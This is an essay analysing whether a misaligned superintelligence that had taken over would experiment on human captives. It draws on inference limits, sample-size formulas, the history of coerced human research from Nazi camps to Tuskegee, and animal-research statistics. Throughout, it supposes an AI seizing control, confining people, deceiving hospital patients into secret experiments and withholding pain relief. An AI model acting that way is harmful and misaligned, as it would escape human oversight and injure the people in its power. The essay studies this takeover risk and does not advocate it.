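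The remaining way to do without an experiment is to predict its result from existing theory. Nobody needs a randomised trial to predict that cyanide kills, because biochemists know which enzyme it blocks and what cells need that enzyme for. Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who knows the underlying mechanisms, as people sometimes do in molecular biology and Newtonian physics, can calculate or simulate what an intervention would do. They think getting such knowledge is close to hopeless in many practical settings, especially complicated ones that involve people. Those who have argued about the powers of a superintelligence disagree mainly about how much of this difficulty is permanent and how much only reflects how little human scientists understand so far.

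### How much intelligence can do with little data

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from very little. The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One day stars begin to brighten and dim, one star each second. After a month and a half people have received about four million bits, and over the following years they work out that the signal is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Another picture arrives every ten years. The third forces a large change to their theory, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

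Much later, they understand the senders well enough to talk their way onto the senders' internet and persuade someone to mix proteins that build tiny machines. All of this takes three days for the senders. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the evidence he had. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

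Yudkowsky accepts that one new bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. This limit is very loose, since twenty bits could narrow a million equally likely theories down to one. He adds that a bit carries no information about anything it is not correlated with. Confounding falls under this second limit. In the two worlds with identical records, every record is equally probable in both, so an AI that read a billion of them would end with the same odds it started with. It could still prefer the simpler world, in which the drug does nothing, because in the other the doctors must miss exactly the patients who would benefit. That preference would often be correct, but the AI could not tell from the records when it was wrong.

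The computational physicist titotal, in *could a superintelligence deduce*, disputes the falling-apple argument. The first few frames would rule out a huge number of possible worlds, but later frames quickly become less informative, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. The frames are also the wrong kind of evidence. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder and might even push them together. Henry Cavendish had to use a 160-kilogram ball and a very sensitive balance to measure the attraction between two objects, and he had to enclose them to keep out moving air.

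In the post, titotal concludes that "intelligence is not magic", because a scientist has to isolate one variable at a time and often needs equipment built for the purpose. An AI could do this work much faster than people did, but it would still need the experiments. titotal also admits that the post's two pictures, of an apple and of some grass, were computer graphics made without any law of gravity, so nobody could have deduced the law from them.

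The argument is convincing about two frames of video, but it goes too far as an argument for experiments in general. The examples titotal gives of evidence for general relativity, the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight during an eclipse, came from observation alone. Astronomers could learn from watching because few other forces disturb a planet and because they already had a precise theory of what it should do. Human bodies are much more like the apples in the wind, since many things affect them at once and no theory predicts their behavior as precisely.

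One reader objected that the equations of general relativity take less than a kilobyte to write down, while a few photographs contain megabytes. Another replied that the AI would also have to infer that there was a camera, a planet and such a thing as an apple, and that these facts are far more complicated than the laws of physics. People are complicated in the same way. The human genome is about 750 megabytes, and knowing it is not enough to predict how a body will respond to a drug. But an AI trained on human writing would already know about cameras, planets, apples and most of medicine, so it would start with much more than two frames.

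Kevin Kelly argues more broadly in The Technium's *Thinkism* that no intelligence could find out how the human body works just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because people have not collected enough of the right data. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. Cells also take days or years to respond. A computer model can run faster than the cell it imitates, but somebody has to check it against real cells at the speed they live. Kelly expects that achieving something like immortality would need many generations of experiments on living organisms, "not even to mention humans".

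Kelly argued that a superintelligence would not transform the world overnight, and he offered this as a reason to relax. For people under the control of an indifferent AI, it is a reason to worry, because the less an AI can learn by thinking, the more it has to gain from experimenting on them. Kelly also dismissed the idea that an AI would solve protein folding within hours of its arrival. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins from their sequences, after training on shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades. This is evidence for both sides, because the experiments were necessary, but once people had run enough of them, software could answer millions of further questions of the same type.

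Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay about what powerful AI could do if all went well. He lists things that would hold back even a very intelligent system, including the speed of cells and animals, missing data, and processes too chaotic to predict. Data in biology is often poor because thousands of other things happen around the effect a researcher wants to isolate. But he also thinks that biologists could make their most important discoveries ten times faster with more talent. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. More experiments would not have helped much, because somebody first had to notice what the existing ones meant.

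Amodei also expects the balance to shift with time, as an AI uses its intelligence to invent methods for learning in a dish what once required a live animal. If he is right, an AI would learn most from living bodies before it has had time to develop those methods. So an AI that had just taken over and was in a hurry would have more use for captives than one that could wait.

### What one more subject is worth

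Even when only an experiment could answer its question, the AI would still have to decide how large to make it. Suppose, for example, that an AI wants to persuade a million people of something and has two messages. It knows that message A persuades 50 per cent of those who read it. Message B is new, and is equally likely to have a success rate of 40 per cent or 60 per cent.

Without more information, each message is expected to persuade 500,000 people. With perfect knowledge, the AI would send B if it was the better message, persuading 600,000, and otherwise send A, persuading 500,000, for an average of 550,000. Perfect knowledge would therefore let the AI persuade 50,000 more people on average, and no experiment of any size could add more than that.

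Now suppose the AI tries message B on some people first, and sends it to the rest only if it persuades more than half of them. With 200 test subjects, the AI has about a 0.2 per cent chance of making the wrong choice through bad luck. A wrong choice means 100,000 fewer people are persuaded, so the average loss is a little over 200 people, and the AI gets about 49,800 of the possible average gain of 50,000.

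| People tested | Expected gain in people persuaded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 23,300 |
| 50 | 42,200 |
| 100 | 47,800 |
| 200 | 49,800 |
| Unlimited | 50,000 |

The first subject is worth 10,000 people, while the second hundred together are worth only about 2,000. All the subjects after the first 200 could together add little more than 200 people out of a million. If holding each captive uses any resources, the AI soon reaches a point where taking another isn't worthwhile.

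The gain also depends on how many people the decision affects. Here it can never exceed 5 per cent of the audience, so with an audience of 1,000 even perfect knowledge would be worth only 50 people. If there is no one left to persuade it is worth nothing, and so is the experiment. (An AI could also run this particular test on its users, without captives.)

The example makes things easy by allowing only two possibilities for message B. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, solve a more realistic version for marketers who try two messages on part of a customer list and send the better one to everybody else. Their formula for the best number of people to test with each message is

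n = √(N·r²/4 + (3r²/4)²) − 3r²/4

N is the number of customers, and r is the ratio of how much individual customers vary to how much the messages are likely to differ on average. For messages that each persuade about half their readers, give or take five percentage points, r is 10. The best test then uses about 4,900 people per message if there are a million customers, and about ten times as many, 49,900, if there are 100 million.

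For a decision that affected eight billion people, however, the formula gives about 447,000 subjects per message, or nearly 900,000 in all. This is by far the strongest mathematical argument for using many subjects. When a decision affects so many people, even a tiny improvement in it is worth a lot, and an indifferent AI would not count the harm to its subjects as a reason to stop.

But the formula counts only the chance that a test subject gets the worse message, not the resources needed to hold a captive. With r at 10, the equations of Feit and Berman also imply that a test of 1,000 people per message achieves about 95 per cent of the gain that perfect knowledge would bring. The other 892,000 subjects contribute only to the last 5 per cent. An AI would hold that many only if doing so took almost no resources and it had no other way to learn the same thing.

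### How many captives

Scientists usually choose the size of an experiment in a different way, by fixing how often they are willing to be wrong. *Statistical primer* and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* give the standard formula for comparing the averages of two groups:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/Δ²

Here n is the number of subjects in each group, σ is the standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals differ), and Δ is the smallest effect the experimenter wants to detect. The two z-values set the risk of error. With the usual choices, 1.960 and 0.842, an experimenter has a 5 per cent chance of seeing an effect where there is none, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of size Δ.

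If the effect is half a standard deviation, σ/Δ is 2, and n is 2 × 2.802² × 4, which is about 63. Effects of this size are fairly easy to detect. Halving the effect quadruples the number of subjects needed, because the formula divides by Δ².

| Size of effect, in standard deviations | Subjects per group | Subjects in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 786 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |

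Answering a single question about people therefore takes between about a hundred and a few thousand subjects. Testing a drug that saves nearly everyone, or a poison that kills nearly everyone, would take far fewer. Very weak effects take more, but an AI would seldom have reason to measure them, because a choice between two almost equal options hardly matters. This is why Feit and Berman find that decision-makers usually do best with much smaller tests than the standard formula recommends.

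Rare effects are an exception. An experimenter needs about 30,000 subjects to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes one person in 10,000. Such a side effect would not matter to an AI designing a weapon, but it might matter a great deal to one committed to keeping eight billion people alive, because it could strike 800,000 of them.

The number of captives would depend mainly on how many questions the AI had. A thousand questions about effects of half a standard deviation would take 126,000 people if each person took part in only one experiment. If the AI wanted a separate answer for each of ten groups, such as the young, the old and the pregnant, it would need 1.26 million. The number of questions grows even faster when drugs are combined, because ten drugs can form 1,013 combinations of two or more.

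An experimenter could reduce the number of people needed in several ways. One control group can serve for many treatments, and one trial can test several drugs at once on the same people. An experimenter can also test each person repeatedly and compare their responses on different days. Repeated testing works for a sleeping pill but not for a fatal infection or an operation on the brain, so the most harmful experiments use up the most people. Survivors would suffer too, because the same few hundred people would undergo one experiment after another.

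Most questions, such as how a nerve responds to a toxin, would also need answering only once. Each answer would improve the AI's theory and so make some later experiments unnecessary. To use every living person just once, an AI would need about 2.5 million separate questions, each about an effect as small as a tenth of a standard deviation and with no easier way to answer it.

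## Past experiments on captive people

Trained doctors and scientists ran the five best-known programmes of coerced research in the twentieth century, and they thought their questions were worth answering.

### Who experimented on whom

The largest documented programme took place in Nazi Germany and the countries it occupied. The historian Paul Weindling and his team matched names across camp records, court files and compensation claims to find its victims. *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism* (Weindling, von Villiez and colleagues, 2016) lists 15,754 confirmed victims and another 12,005 people whose cases the team could not yet prove. Of the confirmed victims, 383 died during the experiments. Another 781 later died from the effects or were killed by captors who feared they would testify. Another 2,956 were people, such as psychiatric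 patients and executed prisoners, whose bodies researchers used after death. Most of the rest survived, many with lasting injuries.

The German armed forces wanted much of this research. At Dachau, doctors exposed prisoners to extreme cold and low air pressure to learn what airmen could survive. They also tested malaria drugs on 1,091 people they had infected. Other doctors tested typhus vaccines in several camps, and hundreds of prisoners died. At Auschwitz, Josef Mengele studied at least 618 twins, and Carl Clauberg looked for a way to sterilise large numbers of women.

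Japan's army experimented on prisoners in occupied north-east China from 1936 to 1945. The programme's centre was Unit 731, led by the army doctor Shiro Ishii, which developed biological weapons and looked for ways to protect Japanese soldiers from disease. Johnson (2021), in *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731's Human Experimentation*, reports roughly 500 to 600 victims a year and no known survivors. The staff called the prisoners "logs". According to Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, the unit and its affiliates employed more than 10,000 people. Staff therefore far outnumbered the victims in any one year, though many of the staff must have done other work.

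Between 1946 and 1948, researchers from the US Public Health Service deliberately exposed 1,308 people in Guatemala to syphilis and other sexually transmitted diseases. They wanted to find a better way to prevent infection, and chose prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients as subjects. The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, in *"Ethically Impossible"* (2011), found no record that anyone had consented, and evidence of treatment for only 678 people. The commission counted 83 deaths, as Urdaneta (2011) reported, but could not determine how many the experiments had caused.

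The same Public Health Service laboratory took part in the Tuskegee study, in which doctors in Alabama left nearly 400 African American men with syphilis untreated to observe the effects of the disease. The study ran from 1932 to 1972 (Sheposh, 2024, *Unethical human experimentation*). The doctors never told the men that they had syphilis. They promised free treatment for "bad blood" and gave remedies that did not work. The study was mostly observation, since nobody infected the men and they lived at home. The researchers did not need to confine them because the deception kept them in the study.

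In the 1960s, doctors at Willowbrook State School in New York gave intellectually disabled children hepatitis to study the disease. Parents had signed consent forms, but the children could not give informed consent or leave.

All of these programmes used far fewer people than their researchers could have reached. *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) puts the Nazi total at more than 300 experiments on more than 27,000 people, or about 90 people per experiment. That average is not far from the 126 subjects that the standard sample-size formula requires to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. The same regime forced more than 20 million people to work for it, so the supply of prisoners evidently did not limit the research.

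### What made the experiments possible

In most of these cases, the researchers went to places where other people had already confined the subjects. Clauberg asked Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, for permission to work at Auschwitz, and Mengele studied a facial gangrene that was common there because the prisoners were starving. Since the prisoners were already confined, adding another subject took the researcher very little effort.

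Even if nobody on Earth could escape the AI after a takeover, it would not necessarily have people in buildings where it could measure them. An indifferent AI would have such buildings only if it was already confining people for another reason, such as to stop them from interfering or because it had promised to keep them alive. If it had killed nearly everyone or ignored the survivors, it would have to build camps for the research.

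The researchers also believed that their victims mattered less than other people. Germany had rules on human research before the Nazis took power. Prussia issued the first state regulations anywhere in 1900, and German guidelines of 1931 required consent and remained valid in principle throughout the Nazi period. Czech and colleagues find that doctors increasingly applied these rules only to people they counted as part of the German nation. American researchers made similar exceptions. In 1943 Joseph Moore, who chaired a US committee on venereal disease, explained that his group had never seriously considered experimenting on psychiatric patients because they could not consent. Three years later he chaired the panel that approved the Guatemala research, which used psychiatric patients.

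An indifferent AI would have no scruples about experimenting on people, so it would not have to persuade itself that some group was inferior. That would make it more dangerous in one respect than these researchers, who spared most people because they were prejudiced only against certain groups. The AI would choose its subjects from everyone alive, according to how useful they would be.

Secrecy mattered too, and two American studies come close to a natural experiment on its effect. In 1943 and 1944, John Cutler and his colleagues exposed inmates of a federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana, to gonorrhoea. Officials and lawyers had argued over the plan for months, and the researchers could use only volunteers who knew the risks. Two years later, Cutler led the Guatemala experiments, with the same aim and many of the same supporters, and there is no sign that he asked any subject for consent.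 In April 1947 Waldemar Kaempffert, the science editor of the New York Times, wrote that it would be "ethically impossible" to infect people with syphilis to test whether penicillin prevented it. Cutler read this and told his superior that they needed more secrecy. His values probably had not changed much between the two studies, but he was much less likely to face public criticism in Guatemala.

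After a complete takeover, an AI would have nobody to hide from. Unit 731 had to bring its prisoners in through underground tunnels, which Johnson thinks probably limited their number. An AI in full control would not have that limit. It might also be able to use robots instead of human staff, and robots would be unlikely to resist as some people inside these programmes did. Eugène Ost, a prisoner who worked as an assistant at Dachau, saved about a thousand malaria record cards that the camp's staff would otherwise have destroyed. Maximilian Samuel, a Jewish gynaecologist whom the SS forced to operate at Auschwitz, removed less tissue than his orders required and tried to leave women able to have children. The SS appears to have killed him for disobeying, but several of the women later had children.

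The remaining condition was an urgent question, usually one raised by a war. Weindling and colleagues found that Nazi experiments increased sharply from 1942 and peaked in 1943. In the United States, Moore expected the armed forces to lose seven million working days a year to gonorrhoea. An AI would face similar pressure mainly during a partial or slow takeover.

Research can also continue after it is no longer needed. Nazi doctors kept experimenting when Germany had clearly lost the war, and Claus Schilling, who ran the malaria research at Dachau, tried to continue it after the camp was liberated. The Tuskegee study lasted almost thirty years after doctors showed, in 1943, that penicillin worked against syphilis. After that, learning more about how the untreated disease progressed could hardly change what any doctor did. People keep such projects going out of habit, or because their careers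 depend on them. An AI that weighed each year's results against the resources it used would have had good reason to stop.

### What the researchers learned

The most disputed results come from the cold experiments at Dachau. Leo Alexander, a US Army doctor who investigated them, wrote in 1945 that the final report satisfied "all the criteria of objective and accurate observation". He wanted American rescue services to immediately adopt its main recommendation, rapid warming in hot water. According to the American television science series NOVA, he later concluded that the results were unreliable, though the hypothermia researchers Robert Pozos and John Hayward have called the data useful.

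Berger (1990), in *Nazi Science*, found "critical shortcomings in scientific content and credibility" in the Dachau hypothermia experiments. The experimenters had no orderly plan, their methods were inadequate, and many of their conclusions did not follow from their data. Berger also found evidence that some of the results were falsified.

Errors in this kind of research can last a long time, because decent scientists will not repeat the experiments to check them. Mydske and Thomassen (2020), in *Is prehospital use of active external warming dangerous*, investigated a traditional warning in emergency medicine that applying heat to a dangerously cold patient before they reach hospital can kill them. They screened 2,302 articles, found eight relevant ones, and concluded that no evidence of acceptable quality supported the warning. They suspect that it comes partly from Dachau, where the experimenters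 guessed that a continuing fall in body temperature could cause dangerous heart rhythms, though one of Napoleon's surgeons had already described the same fear. An AI with captives could repeat its own experiments, so such a mistake would be less likely to last for decades.

Czech and colleagues dispute the common view that Nazi research was mostly pseudoscience. They argue that doctors found this view convenient after the war because it separated their profession from the crimes. Some of the most brutal experiments followed a recognisable scientific logic, and researchers around the world read and used Nazi-era findings for decades. Alexander's team passed the Dachau data to the American aviation industry, and the US Army Air Force recruited some of the scientists. As late as 1988, staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed using results from Nazi poison gas experiments on prisoners,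 and dropped the plan only after colleagues protested.

This does not contradict Berger. An experiment can start from a sensible question and still be badly done. Later scientists' use of a result does not show that it was correct, since they may have had nothing else to use.

Some of the research had a stronger design. In 1943 a German journal published a comparison of typhus vaccines by Erwin Ding, an SS doctor at the Buchenwald camp. *Before thalidomide* recounts that *The Lancet*'s reviewer noticed Ding knew the exact day on which several hundred people had caught the disease, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. Doctors treating an epidemic seldom know this, so it suggested that Ding had infected people deliberately. Knowing the day of infection would also make such a comparison more informative than hospital records.

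Historians also disagree about the value of Unit 731's data. Sheldon Harris thought the data were of minor significance at best. Till Bärnighausen judged many of the experiments unscientific but considered a few, including those on freezing, reliable. Johnson argues from testimony at a 1949 Soviet trial that the weapons research was rigorous too. The US government gave the researchers immunity from prosecution in exchange for the data, but this shows only that American scientists had no comparable data of their own. Powell (2006), in *Cultural context in medical ethics*, credits the unit with some knowledge of how to treat frostbite and with a portable water filter, though engineers could surely have developed a filter without killing anyone.

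The results from Guatemala were worse. The Presidential Commission found that Cutler's team had used methods their own supervisors doubted, and had altered or left out data in summary reports. It judged the results unreliable, so the subjects' suffering produced little useful knowledge.

Hepatitis research is the clearest case of coerced experiments that led to something valuable. Sheposh writes that the studies on children in New York eventually contributed to a vaccine against hepatitis B. Nobody could grow the virus in a laboratory at the time, so the researchers had few other ways to study it.

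The mixed record is therefore poor evidence that experiments on captives don't work, because most of the failures came from careless or dishonest researchers. A superintelligence would be neither careless nor inclined to deceive itself about its results, and could expect to learn more from each subject than any of these doctors did.

### Why captives make poor subjects

Some failures had more to do with the captives' condition. Camp prisoners were usually starving, exhausted or ill. A starved man loses heat faster than a well-fed pilot, so the time he takes to die of cold is a poor guide to how long the pilot would live. Researchers also used some people more than once. A Polish priest, Leon Michałowski, was a subject of malaria research at Dachau in August 1942 and of freezing experiments there in October, when he may still have been weak from the malaria research.

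Captives also have strong reasons to break the rules of an experiment. In 1944, doctors at Dachau tested ways of making seawater drinkable on 40 to 60 Roma and Sinti prisoners, most of whom had survived Auschwitz. *Erwin Deutsch, the Eppinger Clinic* describes how some became so thirsty that they slipped out of their rooms or sucked water from cleaning rags. Any measurement that assumed they drank only what the doctors gave them would have been wrong.

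Fear can also distort results because it changes how the body works. The Berlin anatomist Hermann Stieve used the organs of executed women to study how distress affected the menstrual cycle. In *Anatomist Hermann Stieve used Nazi victims for his research*, Winkelmann and Freiberger (2022) checked his publications against court records because other scholars suspected him of inventing some of his data.

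A careful experimenter could avoid most of these problems. Karl Gebhardt, an SS surgeon, tested drugs for infected wounds at the Ravensbrück camp on 74 young, otherwise healthy Polish resistance fighters. An AI could go further by feeding its captives well, letting them recover between experiments and choosing them to match the wider population. It could also watch them constantly, so that nobody drank in secret.

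A misaligned AI would find its subjects' fear harder to remove, unless they did not know they were being studied. The men at Tuskegee kept seeing the researchers for decades because they thought they were receiving care. An AI that ran a town's hospitals could deceive patients in the same way, much as companies test different versions of a website on users who never agreed to take part. This might produce better data than experiments in a prison, and the victims could never object because they would not know about the experiments.

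But the better the AI treated its captives for the sake of good data, the smaller their advantage would be over other sources of the same information. Healthy, well-housed people require more food, space and supervision than starving ones, and a deception that lasts for years takes a lot of planning.

### How far the comparison holds

Doctors in the 1940s had no computer models of the body and could do much less with cells and tissue in a laboratory than scientists can today. For some questions, such as whether a drug that protected rabbits from syphilis would also protect people, they could not be sure without human subjects.

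Researchers did not always need captives. At Terre Haute, they found volunteers even for a study that would give them gonorrhoea. In the Warsaw ghetto, Jewish doctors who were themselves prisoners studied patients who were already starving, and produced the first detailed medical research on extreme hunger. Some of those patients were unwilling too, and historians have questioned the ethics of the work. Other doctors used captives because it was easier than finding volunteers or waiting for suitable patients, and an AI would have far better alternatives than those doctors had.

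The Nazi experimenters also had motives that an AI indifferent to people would not have. Mengele worked on a blood test that was supposed to tell races apart, and much of the research on sterilisation served the regime's plans to control who had children. Without these motives, there would be no reason for some of the worst experiments, but there would still be a reason for most of the research, because the largest series of Nazi experiments dealt with infectious diseases, which any army might want to understand.

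Ambition was as important as ideology. Scientists wanted discoveries and promotions, and the regime gave them material they could not get elsewhere. Czech and colleagues write that practically all German anatomists used the bodies of the regime's victims for teaching, and that many used them for research. They were unlikely to all be fanatics. For most, it was probably enough that the bodies were available and their colleagues were using them too. This is the closest the historical record comes to an estimate of how often scientists accept such an offer, and the rate is discouraging, though using a body is a much smaller step than experimenting on a living person.

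An AI would probably run fewer pointless experiments than these men did, because it would not need to impress a professor or please Himmler. It would have no reason to invent results, repeat a study that had already given an answer, or collect specimens for prestige. The experiments it did run would have a real use, and sympathy for the subjects would not hold it back.

### The Nuremberg Code

In December 1946 an American military court at Nuremberg began the trial of twenty doctors and three officials for Nazi medical crimes. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, several defendants argued that no international law separated legal from illegal experiments on people. The judges convicted sixteen defendants and sentenced seven of them to death. In their verdict of August 1947 they also set out ten conditions for a permissible experiment, later called the Nuremberg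 Code.

The best-known condition is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". Subjects must also be free to withdraw. The experimenter must avoid unnecessary suffering, and must not begin if there is reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps when the doctors are also subjects. The experiment must also be expected to produce results that benefit society and that no other method could provide.

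The Nuremberg Code influenced later rules but had little force of its own. Czech and colleagues note that no country ever formally adopted it as a legal standard. The Guatemala experiments continued for more than a year after the verdict, and the Tuskegee study for twenty-five years. The court could judge only people the Allies had caught and chosen to try. In 1949 a Soviet court tried twelve men from Japan's biological warfare programme, but many other former members of Unit 731 never faced a court. Some became university presidents, heads of medical associations and company directors, according to Yang and Wang's *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities* (2026).

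Rules like these protect people only when somebody can enforce them. The Tuskegee study ended in 1972 because the public found out about it, and officials at the Environmental Protection Agency dropped the poison gas data because their colleagues objected. Courts, funders and journals can restrain researchers who fear prison or disgrace, or who feel shame. After a takeover, nobody could punish the AI or cut off its funding, and it would not feel shame.

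An indifferent AI might still avoid experimenting on people when it could get the results another way, as the Nuremberg Code requires, but only to save resources. It would have no reason to ask for consent, so the safety of anyone in its power would depend on how good those other methods were.

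## Why scientists use animals, and when they stop

Animal research is the closest existing case of a stronger species studying a weaker one. Scientists have almost complete power over laboratory animals and can breed as many as they need, but they also have a growing number of alternatives. Their reasons for using animals, and for stopping, give some idea of how an indifferent AI might treat people.

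The comparison is weak in one respect, because most laboratory animals are stand-ins for people, and an AI would not need people as stand-ins for itself. The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals in procedures* (2026) classes 64 per cent of the research uses in the EU and Norway in 2023 as centred on humans and 34 per cent as centred on animals. Most of the animal-centred research concerned diseases, feeding and welfare, which matter mainly to people who farm animals, keep them as pets or want to protect them. An AI would have similar reasons to study people only if it meant to keep them alive.

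### Why researchers choose animals

Scientists use animals because some effects appear only in a whole body. A swallowed drug has to survive the stomach, cross the gut wall and pass through the liver, which may turn it into something that harms the kidneys. Tests on liver cells in a dish would not reveal that harm. The UK government's *Replacing animals in science* (2025) lists the inability to model a whole organism among the main drawbacks of current alternatives. Engineers also developed mechanical heart valves in sheep and pigs because a valve has to work inside a beating heart.

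Researchers also have far more control over animals than over patients. They choose an animal's genes, food and dose, assign treatments at random, and can kill it on a chosen day to examine its brain. An AI could do most of this to a human captive, but it could not obtain a thousand genetically identical adults. A mouse is fully grown at about two months and old at two years, so scientists can study a chemical's lifelong effects in about two years. The same study in people would take seventy years or more.

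One room can hold thousands of mice, and a person eats more than a hundred times as much as a mouse, so an AI would have good reason to use mice for questions that do not depend on human biology.

The remaining reason is legal. Regulators in many countries still expect animal data before a company tests a new medicine on people or sells certain chemicals. According to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026), such requirements accounted for 19 per cent of all experimental procedures in Britain, 73 per cent of those on dogs and 88 per cent of those on monkeys. An AI in control of the planet would have no regulator to satisfy, so it would test a substance only if a wrong guess about it would matter for its own plans.

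### How many animals, and how much they suffer

Nobody knows how many animals scientists use worldwide. One estimate for 2015 is 79.9 million, up from 58.3 million in 2005. It combines official statistics from only 37 countries with predictions for another 142, based on how much research those countries published. The total rises to 192.1 million if it includes animals killed for their tissue, animals kept to maintain genetically modified strains, and animals bred but never used.

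Even these figures may be too low. The United States does not fully count laboratory rats and mice, so Carbone (2021), in *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories*, extrapolated from the records of 16 large institutions. He estimated that the country uses 111.5 million rats and mice a year, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of 79.9 million animals for the whole world.

Official counts are more reliable but cover fewer places. Scientists in Great Britain carried out 2.54 million procedures in 2025, the lowest number since the current law took effect in 1986. Of these, 1.32 million were experiments, and the rest were for breeding genetically altered animals. In 2023, scientists in the EU and Norway used 7.97 million animals that had not been used before, almost 10 per cent fewer than in 2018. Without Norway, where scientists use large numbers of fish, the EU's figure was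 6.42 million, according to the European Animal Research Association's *The 2023 EU figures on the number of animals used in research*.

These totals leave out many animals that die because of research. *The fate of surplus laboratory animals* reports that laboratories and breeders in the EU killed 12.6 million surplus animals in 2017, more than the 9.4 million that scientists used in experiments. Some are surplus because breeding a strain with a particular gene also produces many animals without it. An AI that bred people for research would presumably waste lives in the same way, though each generation would take almost two decades to reach adulthood.

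British law covers procedures that may cause an animal at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as a needle inserted by a competent vet. Researchers then report how much each animal actually suffered, using one of five categories.

| Category | What it means | Great Britain, 2025 | EU and Norway, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-threshold | Less harm than a needle causes | 17.2% | Included in mild |
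| Mild | Slight or brief pain or distress | 49% | 51.9% |
| Moderate | An obvious disturbance that does not threaten life | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| Severe | A major departure from normal health and well-being, such as a long illness in which the animal needs help to eat | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Non-recovery | The animal is under general anaesthesia throughout and never wakes | 4% | 3.1% |

The British column covers experiments only. The difference in severe procedures partly reflects what scientists in each place were studying, and the European Commission advises against comparing its member states for that reason. Even so, 8.7 per cent is about 703,000 severe uses in a year.

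These categories are a poor guide to what captives would go through. They exclude the effects of housing and transport, so a weekly blood sample from a person would count as mild even if that person were never released. The figures also come from laboratories where the law requires scientists to limit suffering. An AI would have no such obligation, and might ask questions that no ethics committee would approve.

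But some severe suffering in today's laboratories is unnecessary even for the science. One way to produce antibodies is to inject antibody-making tumour cells into a mouse's abdomen and drain the fluid that collects there. Researchers classed 95 per cent of these uses as severe. The cells will also grow without a mouse. British laboratories did not use the mouse method in 2025, but EU laboratories used it almost 36,000 times in 2023, nearly always in France.

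### Replacement, reduction and refinement

In 1959, the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch proposed three principles for animal experiments, now known as the 3Rs, which British and EU law have since adopted. Replacement means using a method that needs no live animals. Reduction means using fewer animals without compromising the aim of the project. Refinement means changing the procedure or the housing so that the animals suffer less. Under EU law, refinement also includes switching to a species that may be less able to suffer.

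An AI indifferent to suffering would often practise replacement and reduction simply to save resources. It would have less obvious reason to refine its methods to reduce suffering, and whether it did would depend on how suffering affected its data.

### Whether an experiment needs suffering

Pain and stress distort results from animals as well as from prisoners. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, notes in its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* that the stress of laboratory life can affect animals' immune systems, inflammation, metabolism and susceptibility to disease. A scientist who wants to know how a drug affects inflammation therefore has a scientific reason to house animals well, handle them gently and treat their pain.

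One way stress can spoil an experiment is by affecting some subjects more than others. This makes the subjects less alike, so the experimenter needs more of them. In the sample-size formula given earlier, the number of subjects grows with the square of the variation between them. If stress increased that variation by half, an experiment that needed 63 subjects per group would need 142. An AI that could prevent this with better food and a quiet room might need fewer than half as many captives.

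If stress affects every subject equally, adding more subjects does not help. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but the results apply only to stressed people, much as the cold experiments on prisoners at Dachau were a poor guide to how well-fed pilots would respond.

These reasons would often lead an indifferent experimenter to reduce suffering. A surgeon operating on a conscious, struggling person would make mistakes, so an AI studying how organs respond to an operation would probably use an anaesthetic. But the same reasons can count against pain relief, because many painkillers reduce inflammation and anaesthetics change blood pressure and brain activity, which can distort results. A researcher who cares about the subject accepts some distortion or looks for a drug that causes less. An indifferent AI would leave out the painkiller if it interfered with the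 result.

Scientists can sometimes answer the same question in a less unpleasant way. *Guidelines for the Care and Use of Mammals* (US National Research Council, 2003) discusses three mazes for testing spatial memory in rodents. In one, a hungry or thirsty animal looks for food or water at the ends of several arms. In another, it swims until it finds a platform. In the third, it escapes a brightly lit table through a hole into a dark tunnel. Some researchers think the table is the least stressful for rats. But mice often ignore the hole until researchers add loud noise or a fan, so the table may be no less stressful for them than swimming.

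Researchers make animals hungry or afraid in these experiments because they cannot explain the task to a mouse, not because they are studying hunger or fear. They could ask a person to learn a route through a building and offer a reward for getting it right. An AI could do the same with its captives, and a willing subject would probably give better data on memory than a terrified one. For most questions about learning, perception or movement, an experiment on a person would need less discomfort than the same experiment on an animal. The AI might still find threats easier to use than rewards, but it would risk measuring fear instead of memory.

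Other questions can't be studied without subjects who are suffering. The National Research Council accepts that electric shocks or exposure to a predator may be justified in research on fear and anxiety. Testing a painkiller requires subjects in pain, and studying the effects of years of stress requires subjects who have been under stress for years. As *The Importance of Animal Models in Biomedical Research* explains, scientists often create a disease in healthy animals with drugs, injuries or stress, though they also use animals that develop it naturally. The AI could likewise test a painkiller on people who were already in pain, but to study the first hour after infection, it would have to infect somebody.

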